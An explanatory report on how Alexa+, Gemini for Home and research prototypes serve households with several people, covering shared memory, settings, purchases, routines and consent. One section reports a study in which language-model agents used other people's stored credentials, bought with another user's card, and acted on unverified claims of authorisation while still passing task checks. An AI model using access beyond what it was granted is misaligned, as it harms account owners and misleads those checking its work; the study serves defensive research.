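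According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, the account owner can invite other adults, who create their own profiles without needing the owner's password. Invited adults can manage the speakers, the smart-home devices and shared features, including voice purchasing, but they can't open the owner's other Amazon apps and services. So a housemate who can't browse the owner's orders in the store may still be able to ask the kitchen speaker about them. Amazon does not say whether invited adults can see the Remember This list or the request history in their version of the app.

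Under Amazon's terms, a person who uses Alexa agrees to them on behalf of everyone else who uses it under the account. The owner therefore also accepts the terms for housemates who may never have read them.

Separate accounts avoid some of these problems, but Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts. According to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*, people get an individual experience on a device only if their profile belongs to the account on that device, not to another account in the same Amazon Family.

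Suppose two housemates, Priya and Tom, each have an account, and the kitchen speaker is on Priya's. Tom can't switch it to his account, and his profile won't personalise what it does. If he asks it about a note he made on his own bedroom speaker, Alexa+ should find nothing. But he can hear Priya's notes, because the kitchen speaker is logged into her account. What he says to it presumably goes into her history too.

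Two people who share a speaker must choose between one account, which recognises both of them but pools their notes, and two accounts, which keep their notes separate but leave the speaker unable to recognise one of them. Amazon doesn't state this trade-off anywhere. It is an inference from what the company says separately about notes, profiles and account switching. It would be wrong if Alexa+ filters notes by voice without Amazon documenting it, which two people with one speaker could quickly test.

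Priya and Tom might do better to use the kitchen speaker for shopping lists and shoe sizes, and keep private notes on their own accounts through their phones. But they would then have to remember which device to talk to. The households in the Seattle study mostly gave up on permissions for lights, so expecting this much care over every note seems optimistic.

### Moving out, or switching it off

The organiser of an Amazon Family can remove members at any time. A removed member with a separate account keeps the account but loses the shared benefits, while removing someone who has only a profile deletes that profile. The organiser's own profile is not at risk because, according to Amazon's *Remove an Alexa Profile*, the account holder's profile cannot be removed.

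Amazon does not explain what happens to a departing member's dictated notes. The notes belong to the account, so they probably stay there, where the remaining residents can hear them. The person who left would have trouble checking, since Amazon's *Remove a Member of Your Home from the Alexa App* says that removed members lose access to their profile in the app. Anyone about to move out may want to review the notes first.

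A person who stays might want the old Alexa back. According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, saying "End Alexa+" returns the device to the original Alexa, and household members can deactivate Alexa+ without affecting the main account holder's subscription. Amazon doesn't say whether the command changes only the speaker that heard it or every device on the account, or whether a guest could use it.

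Leaving the subscription alone protects what the account holder has paid for, but other people in the home may still lose the assistant they were using. If one partner says "End Alexa+" to the only speaker in the flat, the other will probably find that it has switched back to the original Alexa. Amazon mentions no step at which the other partner could object. Customers can't deactivate the free version in the Alexa app and on Alexa.com, and Amazon directs anyone who wants to manage their stored data to the privacy settings.

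## Gemini for Home: one assistant chosen for everyone

Once somebody switches a home to Gemini for Home, Google makes the new assistant available to everyone there at once, and the home cannot return to Google Assistant. An Alexa+ household, by contrast, can undo its switch with a voice command. Google's switch covers every compatible speaker and display, including any that people add later. Older devices that become compatible afterwards will switch automatically.

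Google uses "home" to mean a group of devices and people in the Google Home app. When the upgrade is available, the app sends a notification. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, the person who receives it can tap "Get started" and follow the prompts, or tap "Not now". Google mentions no step that requires anyone else in the home to agree.

If the home has a Google Home Premium subscription, someone who tapped "Not now" gets another prompt when they open the app, but a completed switch is permanent. If both partners can switch the home and only one wants to, the other has to keep declining, while the first needs to accept only once.

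Google's guide to access levels lists enabling Gemini for Home as a separate permission. Administrators have full control over a home's people, devices and settings, so any of them should be able to make the switch alone.

For a time, a child's supervised account could keep a household from switching to Gemini for Home. Google wrote in its release notes of 27 May 2026 that a home with a supervised child account or a work account could not yet join early access. By August, its troubleshooting advice listed only work accounts as an obstacle. The restriction was technical and gave the child no say, but it is the only case Google documents in which one household member's presence stopped another from switching.

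When one person upgrades the home, someone else's device may stop working properly. In Grush's home, a cheap smart plug stopped working after the upgrade, and a JBL display that stayed on Google Assistant understood fewer of his questions. He advises Sonos owners to wait, because the switch can break the special commands on their speakers. If a housemate taps "Get started" and this breaks the commands on someone else's Sonos speaker, the owner has no way to undo it. This is one journalist's experience, and he thinks the upgrade is worthwhile for people with Google's own speakers.

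Google will retire the old assistant in August 2027, so households can only argue about when to switch. A partner who prefers the old assistant can delay the change until then, if the other cooperates.

### Administrators, members and children

Google's access levels suit equal principals better than Amazon's single account does. Each adult joins the home with their own Google Account, and Google recommends administrator access for "trusted partners" and people who manage the home together. Two partners can therefore have the same formal control as administrators.

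That control lets either partner remove the other or delete the home. Google notifies the person who has lost access but describes no way to object beforehand. Amazon protects the account holder's profile from removal, whereas Google's rules give the advantage to whichever administrator acts first.

Leaving voluntarily can also affect the others, who lose access to any Nest thermostats, locks or cameras that the departing person set up, although the speakers stay. Google doesn't explain what happens to facts the person asked the assistant to save. Somebody has to remove or change door codes by hand. In July 2026 Google made the app's reminder about this clearer, according to Android Authority's *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances* (2026).

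The other access level is Member. An administrator can give a member two extra permissions, Activity and Settings. Activity lets them see the history of cameras, locks and automations, which Google can keep for up to 60 days. Settings lets them manage all the devices and change automations. A housemate who pays an equal share of the rent might have neither permission if whoever created the home invited them as a Member.

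A child under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, joins as a member with both permissions off. The child can't change parental controls or the library of faces that the cameras recognise. These limits make sense between a parent and a young child, but an administrator can give an adult partner almost the same access, much as one woman in the Seattle study gave her husband a child's privileges.

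### Settings for one person and settings for the home

Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant* presents the product as an assistant for the whole household and the Gemini app as a personal one. But the household assistant has both personal and shared settings, and some settings that one person chooses affect everyone.

| Setting | Who chooses | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Match, Face Match and personal results | Each person | That person |
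| Home History, the record of requests | Each person | That person |
| Linked services, such as YouTube | Each person | Everyone in the home |
| The assistant's voice | One choice for the home | Everyone in the home |
| Temperature unit | One choice for the home | Everyone in the home |
| Response filter for sensitive topics | One choice for the home | Guests by default, and always children whose voices it recognises |
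| Voice search of camera history | Household managers | Recognised voices only, or anyone, including guests and children |

Home History gives people more independence than Amazon's request history. If someone has Voice Match and Home History turned on, Google stores their requests in their own account, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Google keeps the requests for 18 months by default, but the user can change this to 3 or 36 months, turn off automatic deletion, or delete a single request. One partner can delete a week of questions without affecting the other's history or voice recognition. Google doesn't say where it stores requests from someone whose voice the speaker doesn't recognise.

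Linked services are less private than the personal setup suggests. Google states that services one person links to the assistant will be available to everyone in the home. Its example is YouTube, where the worst result may be that a housemate's music affects someone's recommendations. But people can also link calendars, photos and notes. Google separately says that personal results should appear only for the right person, but it does not explain how both rules apply to a linked calendar.

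Since October 2026, spoken weather forecasts have used the temperature unit set for the whole home, according to Droid Life's *Google Home Gets 14+ Improvements in Fresh Update* (2026). An American who thinks in Fahrenheit and a partner who thinks in Celsius have to pick one, even if the speaker recognises both of them. They also have to agree on the assistant's voice.

Some shared settings depend on Voice Match, which is limited to six people. In a house of seven adults, the speaker will treat one resident as a guest. By default, Google filters answers on sensitive topics for that person. If the household managers limit camera searches to recognised voices, the seventh resident can't use those searches. The managers could remove both restrictions, but this would also remove them for visitors.

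### What Ask Home saves

Ask Home, in the app's search bar, lets people control devices, search camera recordings and create automations by describing what they want. Google Home Premium subscribers can also have it remember facts. According to the March 2026 version of Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, only administrators aged 18 or over can use it for more than a quick search. An adult with Member access therefore can't save a fact there or ask what others have saved.

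Google requires a clearer decision to save something than Amazon does when Alexa learns preferences in passing. A user can type "Remember that our dog's name is Charlie", or Ask Home can offer to save something and wait for the user to confirm. During initial setup, however, Google does not promise a separate confirmation for each fact. In the dinner couple's case, a remark about lentils should not be saved unless an administrator agrees, but that administrator could agree on behalf of the whole household.

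Ask Home can use a saved fact in later requests. Someone who has told it their working hours can ask whether a parcel came while they were at work. Someone who has saved blue as their favourite colour can say, "Set living room lights to my favorite color." If their partner has saved green, the same request could mean either colour, so Ask Home has to identify the speaker and match them to the colour they saved.

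An administrator can check one fact by asking a question it answers, such as "What is my favorite color?", or check everything by asking, "What do you remember?" The only deletion commands Google gives erase everything, such as "Forget everything you remember", and the assistant then asks for confirmation. Google doesn't mention asking anyone else whose facts might be deleted.

Google offers finer control elsewhere. In the personal Gemini app, users can find, edit or delete saved items one at a time, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google also let users of the old Google Assistant delete single items from their activity page. Ask Home may allow this too, but Google's instructions for it don't explain how.

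Google also doesn't say whether one administrator can see or erase what another saved. It writes that Ask Home learns "your household's preferences" and personalises the experience for members of the home, which suggests shared memory. But it also describes saving things "about you", such as a favourite colour, which would work better with a separate memory for each person.

Under the first reading, either administrator could learn the other's saved facts by asking "What do you remember?", and either could erase them all. Under the second, each would control their own facts, but the assistant might not use a name saved by one partner when helping the other. A mixture is also possible, with household facts stored in one place and personal facts in another. A person or the software would then have to decide whether "we eat vegetarian at home" is a household fact or a personal one.

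### From the app to the kitchen speaker

At first these facts mattered mainly to people typing in the app. Since May 2026, Google's speakers and displays have also used them to answer questions about camera history, as in the example of Alice the nanny.

That example depends on an administrator having saved Alice's name and job in Ask Home, and on somebody having labelled her face in the cameras' library of familiar faces. When a person asks the kitchen speaker "When did the nanny come home?", Gemini can connect "the nanny" with Alice, search the recordings for her face and answer with a time. The person asking doesn't need to know that anyone saved Alice's job, and could be a guest if the household managers have opened camera searches to everyone.

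One administrator's description of Alice can thus determine the answer someone else hears. Suppose Ben replaces Alice as the nanny, but nobody updates the saved fact. A parent who asks whether the nanny has arrived may hear that she hasn't, because Gemini still has Alice saved as the nanny. The parent who saved the fact might guess the reason, but the other parent would have to discover that the fact exists and, if they aren't an administrator, ask someone who is to correct it.

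Google's other examples are more ambiguous. 9to5Google's *Latest Google Home update speeds up Gemini* repeats the question "where is my wife's car". One saved description of a car might be enough in a home with one married man, but in a home with two married women the right answer depends on who is speaking. Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026) says such questions work only if the assistant knows whom and what the speaker means. Neither article tests this with two people.

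The documented change in May applied only to questions about cameras, so it isn't evidence that a dietary fact saved in Ask Home will affect the speaker's recipe suggestions. In June, Google extended saved facts to pets, so a camera notification can now include a dog's name instead of just "dog". One person's information then appears in descriptions that others read, though a dog's name is unlikely to cause conflict in most households.

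Bethan Morgan's July 2026 review in T3, *I'm always forgetting where I put my things*, describes a broader memory. Morgan writes that she used Google's new speaker to remember where she had left things, and that it can also store birthdays, clothing sizes and gift ideas. She advises against saving passwords or bank details because anyone can activate the speaker and ask for them.

Her warning suggests that speaker memories are as open as Alexa+'s account-wide notes. But she doesn't report having her husband ask about something she had saved, so the warning is weak evidence. She also describes deleting saved details under "Personal Context" in the Google Home app. Google uses that name for the memory screen in the personal Gemini app, but not in its Ask Home instructions. The two products may share a memory, or she may have confused them. A user who saved a gift idea on the speaker can't tell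 from Google's instructions which screen to check.

### Fifteen minutes of context

Google's update of 23 July 2026 lets Gemini keep track of a conversation for up to 15 minutes, Android Authority reported. Someone can turn on the kitchen lights, come back a few minutes later and say "Dim it to 50%", and Gemini should dim the kitchen lights. This isn't persistent memory, since the context expires and Google doesn't describe the feature as a way to save facts.

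Gemini can still mix up two people. For example, one partner might ask Gemini to turn on the kitchen lights and then leave. Ten minutes later the other, who has been reading under a lamp, says "dim it". Gemini may dim the kitchen lights if it keeps a single conversation for everyone using the smart speaker. If it keeps a separate conversation for each recognised voice, it has no earlier request from the second partner and should ask what they mean.

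The same question matters more for private topics. Google's "Conversation across devices" home setting also lets people continue a conversation as they move around. One partner might ask about a medical symptom in the bedroom, and the other might say "tell me more about that" in the kitchen. Google does not document whether the second partner would hear about the symptom, and the reports on the July update don't make this clear either.

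Later updates improved this short memory but did not address whose conversation it is. On 11 November, Google announced that Gemini would ask which bedroom someone meant when a command could apply to several, according to ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer*. A similar question could settle whose preference to use, but ID.nl doesn't report one. Two weeks later, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a fix for cases in which Gemini forgot the lights it had just turned off, but no change to saved information or to who can use it.

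### Two instructions for one evening summary

Home Brief is a daily evening summary of what the home's cameras recorded. It requires the more expensive Advanced plan. Administrators can use Ask Home to choose what it includes, then hear it on a speaker or watch the clips on a display.

Suppose two partners, Nadia and Marek, are both administrators, and their doorbell camera faces a busy street. Nadia is tired of hearing about delivery vans, so she tells Ask Home, "Don't mention vehicles in my Home Brief." A week later someone scrapes their parked car. Marek then tells Ask Home, "Always mention vehicles in my Home Brief."

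Google says both partners may save such instructions, and Nadia's sentence is one of its examples, but it doesn't say what the next summary will contain. The phrase "my Home Brief" suggests that each administrator might get a personal version, which would give both what they want. The smart speaker would then have to recognise who was asking, and somebody would have to decide what a guest hears.

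If the home has only one summary, the instructions conflict. Gemini could follow the newest one, which would favour Marek until Nadia repeats hers, or keep the first until Nadia withdraws it. It could also compromise by mentioning only vehicles that stopped near their car. If Google gives the language model both instructions and no rule for choosing between them, the result might vary from one evening to the next. Google doesn't say which of these happens, or whether Ask Home warns Marek that his instruction contradicts an earlier one.

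Marek may not notice if Gemini follows Nadia's instruction, because a summary that leaves out vehicles sounds the same as one from a day when none came. He can ask "What do you remember?", but the answer will reveal her instruction only if he can see what she saved. If he finds it and tries to remove it, the documented commands for forgetting would erase everything, perhaps including the nanny's name and both partners' working hours. He would do better to ask for a separate summary of vehicles, since Google allows custom summaries on any topic and for any period.

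That solves the problem for vans, but not when the instruction is about a person. Nadia might ask the summary not to mention when she comes home, because she doesn't want Marek to receive a nightly record of her movements. Marek might want to hear about every arrival so he knows that their teenage son is back. Giving Marek a custom summary would defeat the purpose of Nadia's request. Google describes instructions about what a summary mentions, but no way for one person to keep themselves out of summaries that others request.

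An adult housemate with Member access is in a weaker position than either of them. The cameras can record him and the summary can describe what he did, but he can't use Ask Home to leave an instruction about it. He has to ask an administrator, who may be the person he didn't want to find out.

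## Purchases, bookings and routines made on one person's request

One person can have an assistant with agency spend money that two people share, fill somebody else's Saturday, or start a routine that runs every morning until someone deletes it. If Nadia dislikes tonight's camera summary, she can ask for a different one tomorrow, but if Marek has the assistant book a weekend away for the two of them, she may have to swap a shift, and the airline may not refund the tickets.

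Others in the household can object to one person's request because that person lacked permission to ask, permission to pay, or their consent. Permission to ask means the assistant will take this kind of request from this person. Permission to pay means the person may use the card or account that the assistant charges. Consent means the people who have to live with the result have agreed to it. A housemate may be allowed to order things through the kitchen speaker but not to use someone else's card. A man who books a Saturday dinner for himself and his wife still needs her to agree to it, even if he pays with his own card.

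### What the two assistants can buy, book and automate

Alexa+ can do much more than Gemini for Home when one person asks for a purchase, booking or routine. Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+* lists restaurant reservations, purchases of "virtually any item" and routines created by voice. Support differs by country, and restaurant reservations were still to come in India when Alexa+ launched there, according to Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with AI powered features*.

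In October 2026, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that Alexa+ would start booking flights, hotels, trains and hire cars through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO within weeks. Later that month, Amazon added more than 100 shopping functions. *Amazon’s Alexa can now manage shopping lists, subscriptions, and check refund status* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that customers can now manage subscriptions and change delivery instructions by asking Alexa. UA.News' *Amazon adds more than 100 shopping features to Alexa*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the example of changing a monthly delivery to one every three months.

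People seem to be buying more by voice than they did on older speakers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that Alexa+ customers were making three times more purchases on their devices, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Unveils Line of Tablets Powered by Alexa+* (2026). This is a company figure without a starting number, so the number of purchases may still be small.

Amazon documents different checks for different requests:

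| Request to Alexa+ | Documented check |
|---|---|
| Order goods from Amazon | Optional limit to chosen people with recognised voices, optional four-digit code, or no voice purchasing at all |
| Buy digital items or pay with Amazon Pay | The limit to recognised voices does not apply |
| Book a restaurant | None stated in Amazon's list of functions |
| Create a routine by voice | A notice once the routine exists |

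Alexa+ can also ask for confirmation before it orders, but Amazon's instructions for purchase controls don't say when it will.

Google lists no purchases or bookings among the functions of Gemini for Home. Its closest example is "Remind me to make a brunch reservation one month before Mother's Day," which leaves the booking to a person. T3's *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* mentions neither. The older Google Assistant let people buy goods by voice after they had set up payment.

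Google's assistant can still use one household member's subscription to serve another. As with music, someone who asks for a film without having linked a streaming service may get it through another person's account. Home Premium subscribers can also build automations in Google's app with a tool called "Help me create". In homes that use Google's assistant, people are therefore more likely to argue about automations and subscriptions than about orders.

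### A restaurant for the Panay family

Amazon's Panos Panay told CNN in January 2026 that his family couldn't agree one evening on where to eat. Eadicicco reported that Panay asked Alexa for the top five places they had wanted to try the last time they were looking for a restaurant. Alexa identified which of the five they had already been to, recommended similar places and offered to book. Panay was promoting the product, and CNN did not report seeing the exchange or hearing from the rest of the family.

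Panay did not say whose choices Alexa recalled. The five places might have been ones everyone liked, or ones that one person had named while the others were out of the room. The family has six people, so a list of five leaves out someone's favourite unless at least two of them share one.

He had told a similar story at a Fortune conference in December 2025, perhaps about another dinner. In that version, according to Gerut, he asked which restaurants his youngest daughter had suggested, and the family went to a sushi place that she enjoyed. To answer him, Alexa needed a record of which suggestions were hers. Gerut adds that Amazon wants Alexa+ to keep track of which restaurants each person proposed and which of those were vetoed. It would also need to record who vetoed each one, since a veto from a brother with a nut allergy matters only when he is coming.

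Alexa's other contributions weren't neutral. Pointing out the places the family had already visited favours whoever wants somewhere new over whoever wants to return to an old favourite. Its recommendations of similar restaurants added options that perhaps nobody in the family had proposed.

Neither account says who accepted the offer to book, or whether anyone did. A parent can decide for young children, but among four housemates it is unclear whose "yes" should count. Amazon does not say whether Alexa checks who accepts. Offering to book is still better than booking straight away because everyone in the room can object first, although a housemate who is still at work cannot.

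### A kettle on Priya's card

Suppose the kettle breaks in the flat that Priya, Tom and Lena share. The kitchen speaker is on Priya's account. Tom asks it to order a new kettle, and Alexa+ finds one for £45.

The account's settings determine whether Tom has permission to ask. In the Alexa app, Priya can choose "Only recognized voices" and select who may buy. If she leaves Tom out, Alexa+ should reject his orders. She can also choose "No one", as Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains, but then she can't order by voice herself.

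If Priya includes Tom, Alexa+ will probably charge her for his orders. According to Amazon's *Can't Place Orders with Alexa*, an order needs a valid payment method on the Amazon account, and the account is hers. Amazon's instructions mention no price limit, so she apparently can't let him buy a kettle without also letting him buy a television.

Priya could add the code described in Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. Tom would then need the four-digit code as well as a recognised voice. But people say the code aloud in the kitchen, and anyone who overhears it can repeat it, so a correct code doesn't show that Priya has agreed to the purchase.

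Lena may have the best reason to complain, because the three of them split kitchen costs and she thought a £15 kettle would do. Tom could owe her an apology even if he stayed within every control Priya has set.

The controls may not restrict Tom. If Priya has invited him into her Alexa app, he can manage voice purchasing too, though Amazon does not say whether he could add himself to the list of buyers or switch off the code. If he can, the purchase limits stop children and visitors but only slow down an adult who shares the app. This is somewhat fair if Priya and Tom have equal authority, since neither can lock the other out for long. But they can also keep reversing each other's settings, and purchases are charged to Priya's card either way.

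The problem is broader for housemates who join an Amazon Family. Amazon requires them to complete wallet sharing, which means sharing payment methods, before they can share Prime benefits such as Alexa+. Someone who joins to avoid the separate monthly fee may have agreed on very little with their housemates about who buys what.

### Lights at seven every weekday

Routines don't usually involve a payment, so these purchase controls wouldn't stop one. In Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*, a user asks Alexa to play music and turn on the bedroom lights every weekday at 7 a.m. Alexa creates the routine, saves it in the app and tells the user that it worked or what went wrong. The user can change it immediately. Amazon doesn't mention any restriction on who can ask for a routine, or any need for someone else to approve it.

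Suppose two partners share a bedroom and one of them works until midnight. If the other asks once for a weekday routine that turns on the lights and plays music early in the morning, it will wake the late worker about 260 times a year. She can turn off the lights each morning, but the routine will keep running until someone changes or deletes it. Amazon's help index *Alexa Routines* lists a way to ask Alexa why it just did something, which could help her trace the cause, but only after the routine has run.

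Her partner had permission to ask, as far as Amazon documents, and nobody had to pay. What he lacked was her consent.

People can also choose whether an Alexa routine applies to the entire home or to one person's profile, according to Amazon's *Create an Alexa Routine in the Alexa App*. Amazon's example is a routine for a partner's profile that plays a personalised playlist when the partner's alarm rings, which is thoughtful if the partner likes the playlist.

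According to Amazon's *Create a Personal Presence Routine with Alexa+*, one household member can also create a routine that starts when an Echo Show recognises another member's face. The routine requires a Visual ID, Amazon's name for face recognition on these displays. A woman who enrols her face so that the kitchen display shows her calendar has not agreed to every routine her partner might attach to it. A routine that turns on a light for her is fairly harmless, but one that announced her arrival to the rest of the house would be more intrusive, though Amazon does not give that as an example.

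### Passwords from several people in one memory

When each person has a separate account, an assistant needs to know which one to use. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) examines what happens when an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, has several people's credentials (usernames and passwords) in its memory. The study used AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users and imitations of everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. It did not test Alexa+, Gemini for Home or any other commercial home assistant.

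They measured three events separately. Exposure means that another user's credential reaches the model's prompt, the text it works from. Use means that the agent acts while logged into that person's account. Change means that something in the account is different afterwards, such as a new order. In AppWorld the probabilities multiply:

Pr(change) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(use | exposure) × Pr(change | use)

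The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds there because an agent can enter someone else's account only with a credential from its prompt, and only a session in that account can alter the records the researchers checked.

The researchers pooled 763 past logins and retrieved the five notes that best matched each of 414 tasks. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, the notes included another user's credential. With other ways of writing and retrieving notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate store for each user brought it to zero.

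But the agents rarely used another person's account. DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions. When the notes presented the credentials as facts about the current user, DeepSeek Flash did so in 3 of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30.

The researchers then built a deliberately risky test. They replaced the user's own credential for one app with somebody else's valid one, under a heading that described the credentials as recorded in "my previous sessions". Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. The models used the other person's account in 80% to 94% of runs and changed it in 11% to 43%. None of them did either when no credentials were stored.

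Sonnet 5 was exposed to the other account in every run, used it in 31 of 35 runs, and changed it in 15 of those 31. Its measured rate of harm was therefore 1 × 0.89 × 0.48, or about 43%. The true rate was probably higher for email, because the check counted changes to an account but not an agent reading someone's messages.

The wording of the memory greatly affected how often the models used the other person's account. Some records listed only the app, username and password, while others added the owner's name in brackets at the end. Notes began with either "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" or "Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail", followed by the username and password. The table shows how many times each model used the other person's account in 35 runs.

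| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner at end | Note, no owner | Note naming owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the owner's name. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, including an earlier set of tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 rarely misused notes that didn't name the owner, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of names.

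Adding a rule worked less well. When the researchers told agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the person asking, misuse of the ownerless records fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, but only to 25 for Sonnet. Just storing the user's own credential alongside those records reduced misuse to one run for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet.

An agent can pass a test of whether it completed a task even when it used the wrong person's account. In one run, a simulated user, Andrew Brown, asked DeepSeek to buy earbuds. DeepSeek ignored a label identifying the stored login as Katie Simpson's, bought the earbuds with her saved card and sent them to her address. The run passed all nine of AppWorld's checks. In total, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed 29 runs in which they used another person's account.

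Labelling a credential with its owner's name protects people only if the name is correct. When the researchers put the requester's name on the other person's credential, DeepSeek used that credential in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19, even with the note wording that had worked so well. In a home, the name might come from speaker recognition, which sometimes mistakes one person for another. The agents also acted on unverified claims of authorisation. When the prompt included such a claim, DeepSeek acted in the named account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8, but neither did so without the claim. Telling a kitchen speaker "Priya said I could use her account" might work equally well, but nobody has tested that here.

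So and colleagues do not treat the risky test as an estimate of how often deployed assistants misuse accounts. The memories they used came mostly from templates. In a smaller test with DeepSeek in a simulated shop that required authentication, other customers' records often reached the prompt but did not increase access to those customers' accounts. A commercial assistant may have similar protections. The experiment also leaves out an ordinary household case, a joint card, where the assistant can name both owners correctly and still lack information about whether one objects to the purchase.

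### Whom to ask before acting

The agents in AppWorld could not ask the user questions. A real assistant could have asked Andrew, "Shall I charge Katie's card and send these to Katie's address?" and he would probably have noticed the mistake. Confirmation is good at catching errors like this, as well as misheard products and wrong dates, but only if the question includes the detail that is wrong, which "Shall I order the earbuds?" would not have done.

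A request for confirmation has to go to someone who is allowed to decide. A Tom's Guide journalist describes how the family's children asked Alexa for a pack of fart noises. Alexa confirmed the purchase, and within seconds speakers in nearly every room were playing them. Limiting purchases to recognised voices might not have helped, since Amazon excludes digital purchases, including Alexa skills, from that limit.

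Asking the requester to confirm works no better when the requester is an adult who knows what he wants. If an assistant read the dates and price back to Marek before booking the weekend away, he would say yes because he asked for those dates, and Nadia would still have to swap her shift.

The assistant could ask her too, but she may not answer before the fare goes up, and a household that has to approve every pint of milk will soon approve everything without listening. It makes more sense to save the extra question for requests that use someone else's money or time, or that set up something ongoing. Who to ask depends on the request. A charge to Priya's card needs her approval, but owning the account gives her no authority over Lena's Saturday or the lights in another couple's bedroom.

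Panay has suggested that Alexa could eventually learn what a household buys and order groceries ahead of time. Nobody would have requested such an order, so Alexa could not ask the requester to confirm it. The account owner would be the easiest person to ask instead, and the rest of the household might not learn about the order until it was delivered.

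## Two research prototypes that mediate between household members

Neither Amazon nor Google describes a way for its assistant to help two people settle a disagreement. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), which explored what families wanted from an AI agent, children thought it could help them resolve conflicts with siblings. One daughter, who had never used such an agent, hoped it would make objective suggestions so that her father would not have to take sides. Two prototypes from 2025, MAP and AgoraNest, try to mediate, though researchers have tested both only briefly.

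### How MAP turns written preferences into a plan

*MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) divides planning for a group among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. It uses three stages from a conflict-resolution method: reflection (collecting what everyone wants), analysis (making a plan and explaining it) and feedback (revising it).

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena, the flatmates with the broken kettle, used MAP to control the heating in their shared rooms. Each would first write down their preferences and weekly schedule. Lena might write that she studies in the living room on Tuesday evenings and likes the room at 74 degrees Fahrenheit. Tom might write that the heating should never go above 70, to keep the bill down. MAP splits these documents into short passages, computes a vector for each one and stores the passages in a database.

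When someone asks the Planner agent for Tuesday's plan, it requests everyone's information from a second agent, the Rule Manager. The Rule Manager creates a form with a section for each person and fills it in by asking a third agent, the Rule Retriever, one question at a time, such as "What is Lena's schedule?" The Rule Retriever looks for passages that share words with the question or have a similar meaning, and answers from the best matches. If it can't answer, the Rule Manager rephrases the question and tries a few more times.

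The form keeps each preference under the name of the person who entered it, so the Planner receives the 70-degree limit as Tom's and the preference for a warm living room as Lena's. Because people type their preferences, MAP never has to identify who is speaking in a noisy kitchen.

MAP's Planner compares the entries, resolves any clashes it finds and writes the plan, without a separate program for detecting conflicts. If Tom's limit is missing from the form, the Planner can't detect that it clashes with another entry. On request, the Planner summarises the rules it used, so Lena can see why the living room will be cold and ask for a change. Her feedback stays in the conversation history, but Lee and colleagues leave saving it in the database to future versions. A compromise that Lena works out using the Planner would therefore not yet become part of the household's stored preferences.

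The evaluation compared MAP with a single GPT-4 chatbot in three scenarios, each with three imaginary users, 60 rules and 12 conflicts. Each system planned five weekdays three times per scenario, for a total of 45 daily plans. The chatbot retrieved only about half of the rules and resolved only 30% of the conflicts in its worst scenario. MAP did significantly better in all three scenarios.

The researcher who designed the scenarios also wrote the reference answers. That works for an office where client meetings take priority over brainstorming, because anyone can check whether a plan follows that priority. It works less well for housemates who have agreed to talk things over, since a researcher can't know in advance what they will decide.

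### Discussion or the alphabet

MAP's housemate scenario includes such an agreement. Three people share a home. One wants it warm while she studies or works, another wants to limit the temperature to save money, and the third wants it cool for parties and warm for workouts. If their wishes conflict, the housemates involved discuss it.

This approach suits household members with equal authority because it gives nobody priority. The assistant only has to notice the conflict and tell the right people. But 12 conflicts in five weekdays would mean two or three discussions a day about the thermostat, and most households would soon want a rule for settling them.

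In MAP's care scenario, a robot helps older residents. One wants company on her morning walk, and another wants her deliveries left at the door. When requests clash, the robot serves residents in alphabetical order of first name. This precedence rule always produces an answer, and residents can't argue for a higher place in the order. But taking turns would be fairer. Under the alphabetical rule, if Alice and Wendy's requests clash 12 times, Alice goes first all 12 times, regardless of what either of them needs.

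Lee and colleagues publish excerpts from the Planner's instructions. The care excerpt includes the alphabetical rule in capital letters. The housemate excerpt says that everyone has agreed on 70 degrees as the normal setting. It doesn't tell the Planner to start a discussion, but it does tell it to make sure that its answers don't conflict with any of the users' rules. That is impossible with Tom and Lena, since no temperature is both 74 degrees and at most 70. Unless the full instructions say more, the Planner may choose a temperature itself.

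### Twelve people planning for imaginary households

For their user study, Lee and colleagues recruited 12 adults aged 20 to 56 through university mailing lists. Each participant spent about an hour with MAP, made weekly plans in two of the three scenarios and took part in an interview.

Ten of them thought detecting and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, partly because people find it draining. Eleven said MAP saved them time and effort. One called it "a huge relief" that would prevent unnecessary arguments. Eight stressed the value of being able to check the system's reasoning and correct it.

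Seven participants also ran into failures. MAP missed relevant rules, misidentified conflicts, or resolved them inconsistently. One participant said it sometimes put their preferences ahead of their roommate's and sometimes did the opposite, which made it hard to plan around. This might have been fair if MAP had been alternating by design, but neither roommate could have told that from the plans.

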